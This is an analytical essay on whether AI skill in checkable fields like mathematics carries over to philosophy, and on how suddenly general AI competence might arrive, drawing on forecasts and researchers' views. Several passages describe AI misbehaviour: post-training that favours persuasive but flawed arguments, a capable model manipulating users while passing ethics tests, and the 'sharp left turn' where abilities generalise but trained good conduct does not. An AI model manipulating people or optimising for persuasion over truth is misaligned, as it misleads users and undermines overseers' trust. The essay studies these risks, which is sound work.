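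Even easy examples of philosophical knowledge can be disputed. Bentham's Bulldog claims to know that stars still exist after they leave the observable universe, though nobody can ever check. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that this knowledge comes from well-tested physics, which gives no special role to our position in space, and that ethics is no different. If the reader is right, a system that is excellent at science would also be good at part of philosophy, which supports the case for spillover. It would also weaken another hope in the essay, that AI could make rapid progress in philosophy because philosophy needs no experiments.

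### Consistency and truth

Reasoning may have led people to philosophical truths only because they started from good intuitions. Bentham's Bulldog raises the worry that careful reflection could leave a system with beliefs that are consistent but false.

Philosophers took an idea from gambling that shows how reasoning can fix inconsistent beliefs. Someone might think there is a 60% chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 60% chance that it won't. They should then be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. They pay $1.20, collect $1 and lose 20 cents whether or not it rains. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and use it to argue that a rational person's probabilities for an event happening and not happening must add up to 100%. A believer in spillover would hope that philosophy could borrow many more such ideas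 from fields with feedback. But nobody can tell from these bets whether the chance of rain is 10% or 90%.

For that, one needs observations. Each observation changes the odds of a claim as follows:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation if the claim is true / probability if it is false)

Imagine that two people give a claim probabilities of 1% and 99%. They then see ten independent pieces of evidence, each three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Their odds rise by a factor of 3^10 = 59,049, which takes the sceptic from 1% to 99.8%, so the two now nearly agree. But if the claim is that time really passes and doesn't just seem to, and every observation is equally likely either way, then no observation changes their odds. They stay at 1% and 99%, and both are consistent, although at least one of them is badly wrong.

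Reasoning can still correct some bad starting points, because beliefs conflict. Someone who finds that a moral principle they are sure of implies they should do something monstrous has to give up the principle or accept the act. They will tend to reject whichever belief fits worse with their other intuitions, so reasoning tends to remove bad intuitions if most of the others are sound, and good ones if most are unsound.

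So a great deal depends on where a model's intuitions come from. They now come largely from human writing, and Bentham's Bulldog points out that current models' answers match the human view that pointless, intense pain is bad. A model's intuitions therefore probably start out close to people's, but it is less clear why general ability would improve them much. The essay suggests that a superintelligence wouldn't share common human biases, such as failing to grasp how large a problem is. That would remove some errors, but not those people make for other reasons.

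### How evolution differs from AI training

AI training and evolution reward very different things, despite the analogy between them in Premise 4. Evolution selected people for success over whole lives, in which they had to find food, raise children and judge whom to trust. RLVR rewards a model for getting the right result on a single task. Models may therefore be better at short tasks with checkable answers than at other tasks.

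Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, has written about AI and philosophy for many years. One of his concerns is that general ability may not bring philosophical skill with it. In June 2026, Forethought interviewed him about whether AI's philosophical and strategic competence must lag dangerously behind its ability in coding, mathematics and science. The experiments on small models give his concern some support, since training on mathematics helped open-ended conversation less than training on conversation helped mathematics.

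Language models have one advantage over early humans because their training text includes thousands of years of written arguments. People had modern brains for well over 100,000 years before anyone wrote down a philosophical argument, so a capacity to reason doesn't quickly produce philosophy by itself.

A model may also lack conscious experience. If one needs to be conscious to understand consciousness, or to feel pain to see why it is bad, such a model would miss part of philosophy however well it reasoned. Bentham's Bulldog answers that AI can learn to mirror the judgements of reflective people, and that if consciousness turns out to be necessary, we should build conscious AI. Mirroring would be enough for a model to match people's judgements on these questions, but it wouldn't obviously help the model correct those judgements.

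Premise 1 is also less secure than it looks. Solving Newcomb's problem wouldn't have helped our ancestors, but winning arguments may have brought them allies and status. If so, evolution selected for one part of philosophical skill, the ability to persuade, which is only loosely connected with being right.

### Arguments that convince

AI developers may be repeating this. Dai worries that a model could learn to do good philosophy from its pretraining text, and that post-training on human judgements could then replace that skill with skill at making arguments that look good.

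Suppose human graders approve of a sound argument 70% of the time and of a slick but flawed one 80% of the time. Before training, a model produces the two equally often. Under the RL formula given in the first section, with β at 0.05,

log(flawed / sound) = (0.80 − 0.70) / 0.05 = 2

so flawed arguments become e² ≈ 7.4 times as common as sound ones, or 88% of the total. The graders' average approval meanwhile rises from 75% to 79%, and the developer sees an improvement.

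Better graders would fix this, but Dai doubts that people can reliably recognise good philosophy. His example is that many professional philosophers take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. A philosopher who takes both boxes could instead cite the many who take one. Either way, one of the two groups must be wrong, and a developer has no agreed way to find out which before hiring graders.

Dai is uncertain whether AI will be bad at philosophy, and he thinks this uncertainty leaves a lot of room for risk. In the comments on his post *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, one reader asked why models wouldn't become competent by default, through transfer from the philosophical literature and human feedback. The reader also expected people to notice if AI was bad at philosophy and refuse to hand power to it, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that couldn't do mathematics. Dai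 replied, in part, that developers will optimise AI for persuasion and that people won't know how to defend themselves against persuasive but bad arguments. The reader's confidence that people would notice seems justified for gross incompetence, but it is harder to defend for errors that only a better philosopher than the user would catch.

### The comparison with badly drawn hands

The post's title refers to a well-known weakness of earlier image models. They could produce beautiful landscapes but drew hands with four or six fingers, or two thumbs. Dai asked which causes of this weakness also apply to philosophy.

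| | Hands | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Good examples in the training data | Scarce | Scarce |
| Unhelpful examples | Common, because most hands in pictures are tiny or partly hidden | Common |
| Making more good examples | Easy, with a camera | Slow and difficult |
| Explicit understanding of what is correct | Good | Poor |
| Recognising a mistake | Easy for almost anyone | Difficult even for experts |

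Philosophy has the features that first made hands hard for image models to draw, but not the ones that made the problem fixable. One commenter suggested that the models' landscapes might be just as bad as their hands, and that people notice mistakes in hands more. Dai replied that a human artist who could paint such landscapes would at least get the number of fingers right. For philosophy, the commenter's suggestion is more worrying than reassuring, because it means a model can make serious mistakes wherever people aren't sensitive to them.

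Image models later became much better at hands, as Dai noted in a comment, so an ability can lag far behind and then catch up within a few years. But general progress may not have been responsible, because many people were working on hands in particular. Some used separate software to repair hands in finished pictures, and others built datasets consisting only of hands. If larger models had fixed the problem without such work, that would be a good precedent for competence by default. In either case, anyone could see when a hand was wrong, and philosophy has no equivalent check.

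According to the same comment, three of the leading models of early 2025 counted ten fingers in a picture that showed eight, and a fourth counted twelve. So the ability to draw a convincing hand was separate from the ability to describe one accurately. The philosophical equivalent would be a model that writes impressive essays but can't find the flaw in an essay. So far, though, models seem to be better at judging arguments than at inventing them.

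### Being able to and being inclined to

Carlsmith expects advanced AI to eventually become capable of good philosophy, the kind that humans would endorse on reflection. He worries more about its disposition, meaning whether it will actually do philosophy that way.

Carlsmith argues that a system better than people at everything is also better at philosophy. This is true by definition, so it isn't evidence that a system better at mathematics, programming and science will be a better philosopher. He also thinks earlier systems may need specialised data and effort to become good at philosophy, and that having this skill early could be important because people will rely on those systems for safety research.

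He is concerned with philosophy because of its role in new situations. People learn what "honest" or "manipulative" means from familiar cases, then have to decide whether the word applies to unfamiliar ones. Philosophers do this deliberately when they test a definition on strange examples. Machine-learning researchers call a similar problem out-of-distribution generalisation, where a model has to behave well in situations unlike those it trained on.

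Manipulation is Carlsmith's main example. Brainwashing someone is clearly manipulation, but it's unclear whether emotional rhetoric is. A highly capable AI that can predict how people will react to what it says would face such questions all the time, and couldn't always ask for guidance. The situation might be too complicated to explain, or there might be no time. The AI might also foresee that one wording of its question would get a yes and another would get a no, so choosing the wording would itself raise the question of manipulation. A model could pass every exam on the ethics of persuasion and still manipulate its users, and tests such as the Conceptual Reasoning Index would mostly miss this because they measure capability.

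A model may be more likely to acquire the right disposition as a by-product of general ability if philosophy has objectively right methods, since it might pick them up while learning to think clearly about other subjects. But Carlsmith suspects that part of philosophy, especially ethics, is specific to humans. For instance, different kinds of rational beings might never agree on whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. If he is right, teaching a model to extend moral concepts as people would is less like teaching it mathematics than like introducing it to a culture. General ability would help the model learn how humans do philosophy but wouldn't give it a reason to prefer their way.

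Carlsmith also argues that feedback is scarcer in philosophy than in other work that is hard to check. Nobody can test a forecast about 2035 today, but researchers can test the forecaster's method on shorter-term or older forecasts. Ethics has no comparable test, and even when philosophers agree on a moral question, they may be wrong.

### Choosing a way of reasoning by its results

The researcher Carl Shulman has proposed using feedback from other fields to decide which AI systems to trust on philosophy. As Bentham's Bulldog describes the plan, developers would train several superintelligent systems, each with its own "epistemic constitution", a set of rules for forming beliefs. The constitutions might differ in how much weight they give to intuitions, how much they value simple theories, or whether they trust judgements about particular cases more than general principles. The developers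 would find out which constitutions do best on checkable questions in mathematics, physical science and forecasting. They would then ask the best-performing systems philosophical questions and trust the answers, perhaps after combining several systems' views so that the outcome doesn't depend on one system's quirks.

This plan depends on transfer of reasoning methods from checkable to uncheckable questions, and it fails if the two require different methods. It could also fail because forecasting accuracy may not distinguish between constitutions that disagree about ethics. Suppose there are four constitutions, which combine a strong or weak preference for simplicity with trust in principles or trust in particular cases. Those that strongly prefer simplicity forecast better, while the other difference has no effect on forecasts, so two constitutions tie for best. These two disagree about whether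 it is right to kill one person to save five, because one relies on the principle that more lives are better and the other on the intuition that killing is wrong. If the developers choose between them because one happened to score slightly higher on the forecasts, they will have settled a moral question for a reason unrelated to morality.

Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the right intuitions may be necessary, but thinks the plan gets about as close to the right answers as we can. One reader of Forethought's newsletter argued that if checkable and uncheckable questions differ in known ways, we should adjust for the differences and ask whether a system's rules of reasoning are plausible in themselves. A reply suggested also testing systems on philosophical questions where we are already confident of the answer. The first reader answered that someone still has to decide which answers count as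 right, which requires the judgement the plan tries to avoid.

Researchers could try a small version now. They could give one model several sets of instructions on how to reason, rank the sets by the model's accuracy on forecasting questions, and check whether the ranking predicts how well the model judges arguments on LMCA, the dataset of expert-rated critiques. A clear match would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show whether the ranking holds for questions on which the experts are wrong.

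Even if a system gave the right answers, people would still have to believe it. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Shulman said that even with very capable AI, society may need to do a lot of work to be able to trust, verify and test honest AI advice.

### A ladder of graders

The other proposal is based on the idea that good philosophy is easier to recognise than to produce. Many people can tell that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit did excellent work, even though they could not do it themselves. Bentham's Bulldog suggests having human philosophers grade AI systems while developers train those systems until they are somewhat better than the philosophers. These systems would then grade the next generation, which would grade the one after, and so on. The graders would mark the quality of the reasoning, not whether they agree with the conclusion.

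How high the ladder reaches depends on how far above their own level the graders can judge. Call this distance g for the human philosophers. If it stays the same in each generation, n generations climb n × g, with no limit. But if it halves each time, the total is

g + g/2 + g/4 + … = 2g

and no number of further generations climbs higher than that. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be surprising if the advantage of judging over producing suddenly disappeared. It needn't disappear suddenly for the ladder to stop, though, since a steady decline has the same effect.

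One of the newsletter's readers doubts that the advantage exists. In chess, confirming that a move is the best one takes about as much work as finding it, because a player has to consider the opponent's replies, the replies to those, and so on. A philosophical argument may be similar if it is only as good as its answers to every objection. A mathematical proof is different, because a reader can check it line by line without considering the alternatives. At present levels, the evidence slightly favours the ladder, because Claude saw what was wrong with two of its three proofs for Dickens.

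The ladder could also end in different philosophical views. A perfect Kantian and a perfect utilitarian might reason equally well and still disagree, so grading their reasoning wouldn't show which was right. Bentham's Bulldog proposes to train several separate lines of AI philosophers and trust them where they agree. But models that learned from the same text can agree because they share its mistakes. The models' unanimous choice of one box in Newcomb's problem, for example, doesn't prove that one box is correct. Agreement would be stronger evidence if the systems had different training data and different graders, but every line on this ladder begins with human philosophers.

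### A forecast

The combined forecast on Metaculus is that AI philosophical competence probably won't be solved within five years of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as people. On will_aldred's (2024) question, *Five years after AGI, will AI philosophical competence be solved?*, the forecast was 11% in November 2025, with 44 people taking part, down from 27% about a year earlier. The question belongs to Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) series, whose questions are conditional on AGI not having caused human extinction unless they state otherwise, so the risk of extinction doesn't explain the low figure.

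The forecast is weak evidence because few people took part and the question may stay open until 2036. It also doesn't contradict the 60% estimate from Bentham's Bulldog, which had no deadline. "Solved" seems to require far more than outperforming human philosophers, so a forecaster could consistently expect AI to outperform them and still answer 11%.

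## Would strong spillover make general competence arrive suddenly?

A forecast about the five years after AGI assumes that AGI will have an arrival date. General competence, meaning work at or above the level of human professionals in nearly all cognitive jobs, has a clear date only if AI reaches that level in the last fields soon after the first. Strong spillover makes this more likely, because progress in any field would improve performance in the others. It does not imply that the overall rise will be fast, although people often conclude that it does. Abilities can improve together slowly, and sudden improvement in one ability doesn't require the others to improve at the same time.

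| | Smooth growth | Abrupt growth |
|---|---|---|
| Shared abilities | Scores in nearly all fields climb together over years, even in fields nobody trained for | One new model is far better than the last at almost everything, including fields nobody trained for |
| Separate abilities | Each field climbs at its own pace, roughly in line with the money developers spend on it | One field leaps while the others stay put, and the next leap comes somewhere else |

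Evidence of spillover helps to decide between the rows. It has little bearing on the columns.

### How quickly tasks fall

A simple model shows why. Suppose an AI system has a single general ability, A, and task i has difficulty dᵢ. The chance of success rises with A − dᵢ along the same S-curve as in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A task counts as solved once the chance reaches 50%, which happens when A equals dᵢ. Any gain in A helps with every task, so abilities in this model are completely shared.

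Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained about 15 ECI points a year since April 2024, compared with about 8 a year before. At 15 points a year:

tasks spread over 30 points: 30 / 15 = 2 years from the first to the last

tasks spread over 6 points: 6 / 15 = 0.4 years, or about five months

Both cases have the same pace and degree of sharing. General competence arrives more suddenly in the second case only because its tasks are closer together in difficulty.

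Suppose one field receives only 40% of the general gain, perhaps because nobody can check its answers. It advances by 0.4 × 15 = 6 points a year, so closing a 30-point gap takes five years instead of two. Weak spillover therefore lengthens the last stage of reaching general competence without slowing progress in the leading fields.

Stronger spillover could also speed up progress. If training raises AI capability in each of ten fields by one point a year, and each of those gains adds a tenth of a point to each of the other nine fields, every field improves by 1.9 points a year. Progress would be faster, but it would still be gradual.

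The 30-point and 6-point spans and the 40% figure are invented. ECI points may also not be equal steps, so a gap that looks like two years could be one or four. Scores on each task also rise gradually. At this pace, going from 20% to 80% takes about ten months on ARC-AGI and more than two years on WeirdML.

Whole jobs can become automatable more abruptly than individual tasks, because each job combines many tasks. Suppose each job needs 20 tasks drawn at random from the 30-point spread. When AI has solved 90% of all tasks, it can do every part of only 0.9^20 ≈ 12% of jobs. The other 88% become fully automatable in the roughly ten weeks it takes to solve the remaining tasks, even though ability grows at a constant rate throughout. The economic effect would be more gradual, since employers could automate parts of a job before the whole.

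### The case for one big jump

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reasons from human evolution. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout. Our ancestors survived by making tools, finding food and outwitting one another. Although evolution never selected them for rocket engineering, their descendants reached the Moon. Yudkowsky concludes that these skills draw on a common core of intelligence, and that a fairly small change to a primate brain was enough to make them all possible.

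His colleague Nate Soares applied the idea to AI in a 2022 essay on what he calls the "sharp left turn". He expects some team to build a system that generalises far enough beyond its training to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without explicit training for its most skilled feats. He also expects the abilities to carry over to new fields while the good conduct that developers trained into the system does not. Soares is therefore predicting that spillover will be very strong and will happen more or less all at once.

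Humans are good evidence that one kind of mind can work in many fields, but weaker evidence that general competence arrives suddenly. The human brain took more than two million years to triple in size, and getting from stone tools to the Moon required thousands of generations to pass on what they had learned. A person raised alone would lack the knowledge to get far with building a rocket. Language models receive that accumulated knowledge during pretraining, so they may already have made many of the gains that people got from culture.

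Thane Ruthenis gives a more explicit argument in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), though he says he doesn't speak for Yudkowsky or Soares. He argues that general intelligence is all or nothing, in that a system either can or can't build new concepts for any environment it meets.

Language models seemed to Ruthenis unable to gain new procedures except through training. If a user tells a model that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asks for 3 + vulpnftj, it answers 2, though it has surely never seen that word used as a variable. Ruthenis explains this by saying that the model already has a procedure for sums, with an empty slot for the variable's name. It also has more general procedures for doing mathematics or philosophy, with bigger slots. On his account, the model can fill these slots with almost anything.

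He compares general intelligence to Turing-completeness. A programming language is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. A language either has this property or lacks it, and a small addition can supply it. But the comparison supports his case less than it seems to, because crossing such a threshold changes what a system could do in principle and may change very little about what it does in practice. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules, is also Turing-complete, but it is impractical for everyday computing.

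Ruthenis partly accepts this. He expects a hidden jump when training first assembles the general mechanism, and a visible one later, when the mechanism gets enough computing power and control over the rest of the system. But he thinks the gap between the two could be very short. Developers already train models with so much computation that a general mechanism that appeared halfway through a training run might grow past human level within a few steps.

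His argument works only if the mechanism grows that quickly once it exists. The all-or-nothing property doesn't imply that it will, because whatever carries a system over a sharp threshold can grow slowly before and after the system crosses it.

### The case for weaker versions first

Robin Hanson, an economist who debated Yudkowsky on these questions in 2008, thinks intelligence is a large collection of tools. In 2017, after DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go from only the rules, Yudkowsky took the result as a sign of how far a simple general method could go. Hanson replied that computer science has produced many simple, general tools with superhuman results. Computers sort lists better than any person, and linear regression predicts better than people in many settings. None of these tools came close to general intelligence, and he doubted that AlphaGo Zero's method would be the last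 one needed.

If Hanson is right, progress should be uneven, since each tool helps with some tasks but not others. It should also be fairly gradual overall, because no single tool accounts for much of the total progress.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, argued for gradual growth in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*, without relying on separate tools. He expected that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already valuable enough to change the world. He answered the chimpanzee argument by pointing out that evolution hadn't selected chimpanzees for skill at technology, so progress looked sudden once a little more brainpower became useful for it. AI developers constantly try to make their systems useful, so they are less likely to miss an easy and enormous improvement.

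"Gradual" in this debate can still be very fast. Christiano's test was whether the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in one year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever sustained.

Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) contrasts two routes to general competence. On the task-based route, AI spreads as electricity did. Electricity is a very general technology, but engineers had to design the lamp, the motor and the refrigerator separately. On the generalisation-based route, a system learns broad skills from some tasks and applies them to others with little or no further training. Ngo thought the second route more likely for jobs such as running a company, because nobody can let an AI practise on thousands of companies for years.

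The order in which jobs are automated depends on whether systems generalise. If developers must train task by task, the jobs that are hardest to turn into training come last, even if they are easy in other ways. If systems generalise, those jobs don't have to wait for their own training material. Generalisation raises the 40% in the model above. This can greatly shorten the delay between the first field and the last, but growth can still be smooth.

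Christiano's argument works equally well whether abilities are shared across domains or separate. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires both that abilities are shared and that competence arrives suddenly, and evidence for one is not enough to establish the other.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers first debated whether single skills arrive suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For instance, the small versions of GPT-3 got almost no three-digit sums right, while the largest got most of them. Nobody would have predicted this from the small models' scores alone.

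Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jump often comes from the scoring rule. For example, a scorer might give credit for a sum with a four-digit answer only if every digit is right.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6% |
| 80% | 41% |
| 95% | 81% |

As with the steps of an exploit, steady improvement in the parts produces a steep rise in complete successes. When the three researchers scored arithmetic by how many characters were wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer.

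All-or-nothing scoring explains many of the jumps, but they still matter. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so a person who needs the answer sees the model go suddenly from useless to useful. Du and colleagues (2024) also found that on some tasks, models do no better than chance until their error in predicting text falls below a certain level, even with smoother scoring.

Induction heads, traced by Olsson and colleagues (2022), are one well-studied case of a shared mechanism that forms abruptly. These small circuits look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it, which helps with any text that repeats itself, from poems to programs. They form within a narrow window early in training, and the model's ability to use earlier parts of a text improves sharply at the same time. This is roughly the hidden jump that Ruthenis describes, on a tiny scale,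 but it produced only a small bump in the model's overall error and nothing like general intelligence.

The emergence results are also some evidence against a common core, because different abilities appeared at very different model sizes. If one mechanism had suddenly improved performance in every field, the jumps should have come at similar sizes.

### Progress since 2024

The biggest recent break in the trend came with reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. In June 2024 the best ECI score was 130. In September OpenAI released o1-mini, which scores 136.6 in Epoch AI's data. That 6.6-point gain is more than a year's progress for models without this kind of reasoning, which Epoch AI estimates improve by 6 points a year. OpenAI's o1 added another 6 points in December.

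No model in the list has made a jump that large since. From o1 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, new models broke the record eleven times, and the largest step was 3.2 points. Epoch AI describes the growth since September 2024 as linear, at 14 points a year. The list leaves out Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the leap in computer security, so it could be missing a larger step.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight growth curves to early data on AI capabilities, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, and checked how well each predicted the next six months. On three of four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures,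 so the data can't rule out a curve that keeps bending upwards.

The speed-up wasn't fully general either. The three measures that showed it rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check and developers have concentrated their training. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no sign of acceleration. That may be because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers have had little reason to train for, or because there were too few older scores to detect a change. If the new kind of training had improved some common core, WeirdML is one place we would hope to see it.

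By late 2026, the unevenness of AI abilities had become stranger. In *AI #196*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but he also calls AI models remarkably bad at writing. He notes in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra equals Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI, but judges in *AI #197* that Astra became more intelligent while getting worse in many forms of usefulness. These are one heavy user's impressions, and taste in prose differs. Still, Hanson would expect such a wide gap between proofs and essays, and anyone who believes in a common core has to explain it.

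Other evidence fits Hanson's picture less well. He expected a long series of separate tools, but one type of model, trained largely by one family of methods, now does mathematics, programming, security work and a good deal of legal explanation. Developers do add training for each field, so abilities aren't fully shared, but they share far more underlying technology than sorting and regression did.

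Ruthenis's view is the easiest to check because he concluded from it that systems short of general intelligence would be useless for real intellectual progress, even as research assistants. In November 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported on an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the investigation found that AI had roughly doubled the company's rate of progress, mostly by assisting human researchers. So either today's models already have the general mechanism and it arrived without an obvious jump, or a system can do valuable research without it. Both possibilities weaken the case for a sudden transition, though neither rules out a later one.

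A cleaner test would be to remove one scientific field from a model's training data, pose the problems that led people to invent the field, and see whether the model reinvents it. Success still wouldn't prove that the model had created a new concept, since it might only have combined ideas from distant fields that no single person knows.

Yudkowsky and Christiano made forecasts in 2022 that bear on a related disagreement. Christiano gave about an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025, both OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal scores. Since Yudkowsky considered this outcome about twice as likely, it roughly doubles the odds of his view relative to Christiano's. But the bet tested the speed of progress in one field with checkable answers, not whether all fields would advance suddenly at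 the same time.

Christiano has since said that his most obvious error was about speed. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) quotes him as saying that things "have moved way faster than I anticipated". He now takes seriously the possibility of superintelligence within a year, based on the automation of AI research, which doesn't require a common core.

### How everything could jump without spillover

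Competence can appear in several domains at once without any spillover between them. The simplest way is for developers to apply one new method to every domain, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero. In 2017 the same program learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and in chess it overtook one of the strongest existing programs after about four hours. Superhuman play appeared in all three games at almost the same time, but DeepMind trained a separate network from scratch for each game, so nothing learned in one game carried over to another.

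Reasoning models may partly repeat this pattern in language models. Epoch AI notes that several things changed within a few months in 2024, including much heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation for each answer. Some of the gain was probably spillover from mathematics and programming, and some came from letting the model think for longer about everything. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* likewise credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment for a model the company calls state of the art in fields from browsing to science. When a developer improves all of these before one release, many scores can jump at once even without spillover between domains.

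A method that let a model keep improving its own weights through practice, in any subject, would be a larger step of the same kind. AlphaZero could improve this way at board games because the rules determine who won. In other subjects, the model would have to judge which of its answers were better, and the accuracy of that judgement would limit how far it could improve.

Automated research could also make general competence arrive suddenly, by working on many fields at once. Suppose general competence requires separate training material for 50 fields, and a team needs six months to build it for one. Five human teams would take five years. Fifty AI teams working at the same speed would take six months, and the next model would then improve in all 50 fields. To outsiders, this would look the same as a sudden growth in shared abilities, although nothing learned in one field had helped with another.

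Progress in AI research also differs from progress in other domains because it feeds into the training of every later model. A system that was superb at machine learning and mediocre at everything else could still help build a successor that was good at law. The successor's legal skill would come from better training methods or data, so no skill would have to transfer between domains within a single model.

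METR's findings suggest that something like this has started. Anthropic's scores on its own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute isn't the reason. METR's very uncertain estimate is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

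Faster progress across the whole frontier would make competence in different fields arrive sooner and closer together, even if spillover didn't change. If the frontier went from 15 points a year to 1.9 times that, the 30-point spread in the model above would take just over a year to cover, and the field with 40% of the gain would take 2.6 years instead of five.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the 1.9. Infobae reports METR's own warnings that the index consists of easily checked tasks and may overstate the real improvement, and that the earlier pace may have been unusually low. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust its judgement. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the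 company's research but says it's hard to tell exactly how much.

The public data give some support for an acceleration. On Epoch AI's scores, Anthropic's best model improved by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then until June 2026. But Anthropic was 3 points behind OpenAI in September 2025 and held the record by June, so part of the faster gain was catching up. Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that someone who looks only at released models can see a single jump at Mythos, with progress otherwise at the old pace. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on Anthropic's unreleased models.

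How much further automation can push the pace depends on the work it doesn't reach. If AI makes a share f of the work k times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / k)

Anthropic's staff told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats such answers as very weak evidence, but they could be consistent with an overall doubling. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast, the overall speed-up is about 2. Making that 55% 100 times as fast would raise the overall speed-up only to 2.2, while extending the twelvefold gain to 90% of the work would raise it to 5.7.

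A sudden acceleration would be most likely when AI takes over the parts of research that people still do, such as choosing which experiments to run or recognising a bad result. Even then, time spent waiting for experiments to finish would limit the speedup. If a researcher spends one week designing an experiment and three weeks training the model, an AI that designs it in an hour shortens the cycle from four weeks to about three.

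Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, nonetheless expects much faster gains within a year or two, as AI begins to automate its own field the way it has mathematics. By his account, AI produced more mathematical advances in October 2026 than were made in the previous decade. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he considers machine learning similar to mathematics, though messier and more limited by computing power, and that far more money is going into automating it. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but said it had changed its mind several times during the investigation and wasn't confident.

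Even very fast research wouldn't improve AI equally in every field. Automated researchers could write a million programming exercises in a night, but they couldn't speed up a clinical trial, and they would have no agreed answer to Newcomb's problem to grade against. In fields like medicine and decision theory, progress would have to rely on spillover or on trusted judges.

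## What do published forecasts assume about spillover?

Anyone who forecasts general AI competence has to assume something about how AI will improve in fields that developers can't easily train for. Some forecasters expect automated AI research to improve AI's performance in every other field within months, while others expect progress in each field only once there is training material for it. Two forecasters can therefore agree on the year programming will be automated and still disagree by decades about when AI will do all professional work.

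### From coding to everything else

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a chain of milestones. The first is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading developer would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030.

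Reaching this milestone takes little spillover, because developers train on programming directly. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimate the date from coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. They assume that the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate, so

months left = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

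Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 at the milestone, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1. That gives 5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months, or about May 2028. Even a present uplift of 1.04, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, would make the date only about two years later.

The next stage of the model covers research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Taste is harder to check than code, so the forecast depends on taste improving as AI models become more capable in general. The speed of that improvement is the most important setting for everything after coding. With Kokotajlo's value of 3.0, superintelligence arrives about a year after the automated coder. According to the AI Futures Project, changing only that value in Kokotajlo's version to Lifland's 2.1 lengthens the gap to 1.75 years.

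Lifland has since raised his value to 2.3 because of a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. In its preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste. But the tasks had verifiable answers, so they may not test the parts of taste that developers can't train directly.

The next step is top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model measures capability on a single scale, effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. Using one scale for every field in effect assumes a strong common cause, so that better research raises ability in law and medicine as well as coding. The AI Futures Project itself calls the idea that a single number determines capability increasingly fraught.

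Lifland also points out that the model implicitly assumes that data improve in proportion to algorithms. He thinks correcting this would make the forecast date for the automated coder a bit later. The correction should be larger for fields such as management, which have far less practice material than programming.

Spillover matters most in the last step, from automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI, and Halstead adjusts this step by hand. In each simulation, he caps its length at two, five or ten years, or leaves it uncapped, with equal probability. A quarter of the time, he also sets a minimum of six months to account for delays that the model leaves out. These limits are guesses, though reasonable ones.

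### The November update

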